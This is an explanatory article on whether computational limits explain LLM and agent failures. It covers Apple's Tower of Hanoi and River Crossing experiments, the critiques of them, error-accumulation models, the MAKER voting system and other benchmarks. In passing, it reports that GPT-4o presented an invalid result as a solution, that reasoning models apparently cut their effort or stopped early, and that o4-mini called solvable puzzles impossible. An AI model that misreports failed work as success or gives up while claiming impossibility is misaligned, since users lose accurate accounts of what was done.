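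Vianai has also said that Hila uses a group of models to review answers for errors. That may well be useful, but it fits poorly with the Sikkas' argument about A₁ and A₂.

Vishal Sikka has a commercial interest in this remedy, because he runs Vianai, a company that sells it. The paper cites Vianai's website as an example of rigorous approaches that can augment or constrain LLMs. Its acknowledgments name three people at Vianai, one of whom contributed measurements. These ties are a reason to want outside evidence for Sikka's claims about Hila, though they don't affect whether the paper's argument is correct.

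### ServiceNow's reply

ServiceNow also has products to defend. Amit Zavery said its agents rely less on an LLM. According to Briefly, the company also said that they draw on 20 years of experience and 80 billion instances of workflows, which are fixed business procedures such as approving an expense claim or resetting a password. ServiceNow described the model as a small part of the product.

Dividing the work between the model and ordinary software can address an argument about computation, which the number of past workflows doesn't. If the model only works out which procedure an employee needs and the software carries it out, the model's limit doesn't apply to the procedure, though the model may still pick the wrong one.

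How small a part the model plays depends on the product. When ServiceNow reported its fourth-quarter 2025 results, it also announced that it was building Anthropic's Claude models into its platform. According to Tech Defused's *ServiceNow posts Q4 and full year 2025 results*, the models are meant for developing applications and running "mission-critical workflows".

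## Where models fail in measured tests

To support their doubts about reasoning models, Sikka and Sikka cite an experiment by Apple researchers that found a "reasoning collapse" on harder versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that the Sikkas say "inherently requires an exponential time computation". The collapse begins when the solution is only a few hundred moves long, which is millions of times below the limit the Sikkas' formula implies.

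### Apple's puzzles

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and D disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player first has to move the other D − 1 disks to the second peg, and then has to move them again to put them on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves.

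*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used this puzzle and three others. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers trade places along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver restacks blocks. All four puzzles can be made larger without changing the rules, and a simulator checked every move.

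The researchers mainly compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They analyzed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and none of the models had tools.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds of model failed every time. Claude with reasoning was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves). The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves).

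The reasoning models also wrote fewer reasoning tokens near the point of collapse, although most were well below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a fundamental limit on what extra reasoning can achieve. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) mentions another possibility, that the models implicitly recognized that they could not finish and reduced their effort. The models failed at almost the same point even when the prompt included a complete algorithm for the puzzle.

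### The limit the formula predicts

The time needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi grows exponentially with the number of disks, D, only because the solution has so many moves. Each move is easy to find. On every other move, the player moves the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs. On the moves in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The player only has to know the current position, the previous move and the smallest disk's direction, which depends on whether D is odd or even.

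For a 500-token prompt and the width of Llama-3.2-3B, N²·d is 500² × 3,072, or 768 million operations. An eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, and the smallest puzzle with more than 768 million moves has 30 disks. Even if each move takes 100 operations, a puzzle needs 23 disks to exceed 768 million operations. The software also runs the model again for every token of the answer, so the total computation grows with the solution's length. The argument about operations therefore gives no reason for a model to fail at eight disks.

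River Crossing fits the argument even less well. Claude failed the puzzle with three pairs of actors and agents, which takes 11 moves to solve. The six people and the boat can each be on either of two banks, so there are at most 2⁷, or 128, arrangements. Shojaee and colleagues point out that this search space is much smaller than the one for eight-disk Hanoi. They suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training, and conclude that computational complexity alone doesn't predict which puzzles are hard for a model.

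### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is a reply that Lawsen says Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote. It raises two objections to the experiment. First, a move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 available. Second, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Apple's researchers included these unsolvable puzzles and counted every attempt as a failure.

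Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely. This shows that the models can state the method, but not that they can carry it out for 32,767 moves.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Neither objection explains the collapse at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. To explain this collapse, Lawsen suggested that models choose to stop early, citing one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures, but in Apple's eight-disk tests the first illegal move typically came after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, so the models were also making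 mistakes.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, blamed the models' failures on the ban on tools. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed at River Crossing with five pairs and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. It simulated its first strategy, found that it was wrong, and chose another. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model with the same tool, ran a flawed strategy and presented the invalid result as a solution.

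### Errors that add up

Khan and colleagues also pointed out that a long solution gives a model many chances to slip. If each of s moves is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole solution is correct with probability pˢ. The table applies this formula to Hanoi:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
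| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

If a model makes each Tower of Hanoi move correctly 99.9 percent of the time, regardless of the number of disks, its success rate on the whole puzzle falls from 77 percent with 8 disks to 2 percent with 12. A sharp drop in success can therefore occur without a limit on what the model can compute.

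This affects how to interpret an April 2026 retest. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both much newer than those in Apple's experiment. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles and dropped sharply beyond a size that varied by puzzle.

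Utsho and colleagues argue that a model with genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests brittle shortcuts. But they also give the formula pˢ for the Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. A model that applies the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate would show the same abrupt drop.

The formula assumes a constant error rate, which doesn't fit Apple's results. A typical first mistake around move 50 suggests an error rate of about 2 percent per move. At that rate, Claude would have solved only 53 percent of the five-disk puzzles (0.98³¹), but it solved nearly all of them. Claude also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, yet got past move 100 with 10. With a constant error rate, first mistakes would not come earlier in a larger puzzle. The chance of a mistake on each move seems to rise with the size of the puzzle.

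Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the assumption of independent errors fits the data poorly. They attribute mistakes to slightly imprecise attention. To add two long numbers, for example, a model needs only a few digits at each step and should ignore the rest. If its weights are slightly off, every irrelevant digit contributes a small error, and the model produces a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. The same weights process every digit, so the errors tend to point in the same direction instead of canceling out.

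With some further assumptions, they derive a formula for accuracy that depends on the length of the task, c, and two numbers fitted to each model and prompt. One is a noise rate, r. The other, q, is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. For q = 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²)).

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 percent at a length of 50, 63 percent at 100 and 22 percent at 200. Accuracy stays high at first and then falls quickly, but the way the model fails does not change at any length.

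Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It fit most of the results closely, deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. One task was to reverse a list, which takes about as many steps as the list has items, so a shortage of operations can't explain why accuracy fell as the lists got longer.

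Shojaee and colleagues tested whether the mistakes come from randomness in choosing each token by running DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the highest-scoring one. The model then failed every eight-disk puzzle, whereas with randomness it had solved 18 percent of them. Random choice is therefore not the main cause. The test doesn't rule out imprecise attention, which would cause errors even without randomness.

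### A million moves without an error

If accumulated error is the problem, a system that catches mistakes as they happen should get much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called MAKER. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training.

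MAKER works one move at a time:

1. A program gives the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asks for the next move and the resulting position.
2. The program discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
3. It calls the model repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
4. It records the winning move and starts the next call from the winning position.

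To see how well voting works, suppose there is only one plausible wrong answer. The model gives the right answer with probability p and the wrong one with probability 1 − p. Any series of votes that the right answer wins contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a series that the wrong answer wins. The original series is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one, so those are also the odds that the right answer wins. The probability of getting one step right is therefore

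1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

and raising this to the power s gives the probability of getting all s steps right.

At 99 percent accuracy per call, (1 − p)/p is 1/99. With a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps. Over 1,048,575 steps, that makes about 1.08 expected errors, so the chance of a perfect run is e^(−1.08), or about 34 percent. A lead of four votes reduces the expected errors to about 0.011:

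| Required lead (k) | Expected errors in 1,048,575 steps | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,486 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 107 | Almost 0 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.011 | 99% |

GPT-4.1 mini was more than 99 percent accurate, with an error rate on the order of one in a thousand. At that rate, the three-vote lead that Meyerson and colleagues used gives a 99.9 percent chance of a perfect run. The lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

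Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, however, it repeated errors on some steps, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted responses reduced these repeated errors. Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 percent of the time, apparently because the reasoning had become confused.

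The steps also have to be small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, two responses would rarely agree on all of them. At 99 percent accuracy per move, the formula gives an expected cost roughly 23,000 times higher than with one move per call.

Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per step hardly changed as they added disks. In Apple's experiment, where a model wrote the whole solution in one response, the model sometimes made mistakes earlier on larger puzzles. The difference suggests that the long context causes the errors more than the puzzle does. *LEAD* (2026) compares the same two arrangements on Hanoi and Checker Jumping. It has the model write out the position after every move, so that a badly chosen move can be distinguished from a mistake in updating the board.

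In the million-step experiment, the model received both the strategy and the breakdown into steps, so the result doesn't show that an agent can plan a task of this length. Hanoi is also unusually convenient because all the steps are alike and each answer is short enough to compare exactly. Two correct paragraphs of a legal brief, for example, would rarely match word for word. The experiment does show that failure on the puzzle is not evidence of a limit on computation, because a weaker model, called one move at a time, made about 4,000 times as many moves as an eight-disk puzzle requires.

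### Time complexity and the tokens a model uses

Hanoi is a single puzzle, so it can't show whether problems with higher time complexity are generally harder for models. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, tested this on twelve standard problems from computer science. They gave each problem, in sizes from 10 to 100 items, to five open-weight models without tools. They then ranked the problems by worst-case time complexity and, separately, by the average number of tokens each model wrote.

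The two rankings had almost nothing in common. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the correlations for the five models ranged from 0.008 to 0.213. With only twelve problems, a modest relationship could still exist, but a close one is unlikely. Some of the averages over all models and sizes are:

| Problem | Worst-case time | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest sum of neighboring numbers in a list | n | 4,411 |
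| Sort a list | n·log n | 5,466 |
| Find four numbers with a given total | n³ | 1,968 |
| Find the four numbers whose total is closest to a target | n³ | 10,926 |
| Subset sum | 2ⁿ | 3,508 |

The models used more tokens on sorting than on subset sum, which is NP-hard. One of them, Nemotron-253B, also needed more tokens to reach 50 percent accuracy when sorting 80 numbers than when solving an 80-number subset sum problem. Wu and colleagues explain that sorting requires a long answer with every item correct, while a model can often find a suitable subset by trying a few likely combinations.

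This is consistent with complexity theory, because subset sum is hard only in the worst case. In the sample prompt, every number is below 100. If that is also true of the 80-number lists, no total can exceed 8,000. There are about 10²⁴ subsets, so an average of more than 10²⁰ share each possible total, and a model has to find only one. A standard program that keeps track of reachable totals takes about 80 × 8,000, or 640,000, steps. Wu and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence about how models do on hard subset sum problems, which involve much larger numbers. It does show that NP-hardness doesn't predict whether a model will fail on a typical case.

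Finding four numbers with a given total and finding four whose total is closest to a target have the same worst-case time complexity, but the second took over five times as many tokens. In the first problem, a model can stop as soon as it finds the right total. In the second, the prompt states that no exact match exists, so to be sure of its answer, the model has to rule out anything closer. The Sikkas make a similar point about the traveling salesperson problem, and here the extra work shows up in the number of tokens.

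Wu and colleagues then measured difficulty more directly by cutting off each model's reasoning at various points between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens and asking for an answer each time. They counted a problem as harder if the model needed more tokens to become accurate. This measure of difficulty had an average correlation of 0.60 with the length of the correct answer, 0.33 with the memory an ordinary program needs and 0.28 with the program's running time. Errors also have more chances to accumulate in long answers.

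### Simulating abstract machines

Other tests seem to support the Sikkas better. For *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 tasks based on a classification of languages that Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956. Each level requires a machine with more powerful memory than the level below. Fixed memory is enough to check whether a string ends in "ab", but checking that some number of a's precedes an equal number of b's requires a stack, where the machine can add and remove items only at the top. The highest level requires a Turing machine.

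In a typical task, the model receives the rules of a machine and an input, and has to report such things as the number of steps the machine takes and the state it ends in. An answer counts as accurate only if every part is right. The last column of the table is the plain average of the published figures for all twelve models:

| Level | Memory | o3 | GPT-5 | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Fixed | 33% | 25% | 22% |
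| Context-free, deterministic | Stack | 21% | 7% | 13% |
| Context-free, nondeterministic | Stack, with a choice of moves | 29% | 19% | 16% |
| Context-sensitive | Proportional to the input | 25% | 21% | 10% |
| Recursively enumerable | Unlimited | 22% | 22% | 11% |

Average accuracy fell unevenly, by about half, from the lowest level to the highest. Dong and colleagues describe the decline as sharp and consistent from level to level, but GPT-5 did worst at the second level and about equally well at the top two. Within each level, accuracy dropped as the input got longer.

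These levels describe the kind of memory a task needs, not how long it takes. Ordinary programs solved all the tasks in less than a thousandth of a second. A computer that does a billion steps a second takes fewer than a million steps in that time, far below N²·d for a prompt of 500 tokens. The models were often wrong even about machines with fixed memory, the simplest kind.

Results from repeated attempts are further evidence against a ceiling. DeepSeek V3.1 answered 12.5 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When Dong and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of 32 attempts was right, the figure was 39 percent, and it was still rising by about 5 percentage points with each doubling of attempts. Each attempt has roughly the same computation available. If that were too little for a task, only a lucky guess could succeed, which is unlikely when several numbers have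 to be right at once. Dong and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is inefficiency rather than an absolute limit. They estimate that exceeding 90 percent would take more than 10,000 attempts per question and a perfect way to recognize the right answer.

They also had DeepSeek V3.1 rate the wrong answers. The ratings suggested that the models mostly interpreted the machines correctly but made mistakes when applying the rules step by step. This evidence is weaker because DeepSeek V3.1 was also one of the models tested, but it agrees with Apple's finding that models fail at about the same point even when the prompt includes the algorithm.

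### What agents had done by late 2026

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In March 2025, it estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in Apple's experiment, could complete about half of the tasks that take a person 50 minutes. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

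These measurements don't test the Sikkas' formula directly, because they use the time a task takes a person rather than the number of operations it requires. They are consistent with errors accumulating over many steps. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of error, an agent has about a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps without one. At 0.1 percent, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. Better models and better checking can therefore let agents complete longer tasks, even if computation per pass still grows with prompt length in the same way.

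Some of the work was also complex in the ordinary sense. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Whether this was possible had been an open question for decades. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, according to the three researchers, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas, and they verified, simplified and clarified the result.

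Searching for a proof can take exponential time in the worst case, but worst-case bounds don't apply to a single problem like this one.

This record refutes the widespread press reading of the Sikkas' paper, that mathematics sets a low limit on how complex agents' work can be. Agents have gone well past any such limit, and the puzzle tasks that models fail need far fewer operations than the models perform.

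These tests don't check the narrower claim that a model cannot carry out more operations than it has available, because none of them comes near that limit. To test it, researchers would need to do something like give a model without tools a short prompt asking for the output of an unpredictable program after a trillion steps. The failures are still a practical reason for the "extreme care" that the Sikkas recommend, because models make mistakes even on tasks well within that limit.
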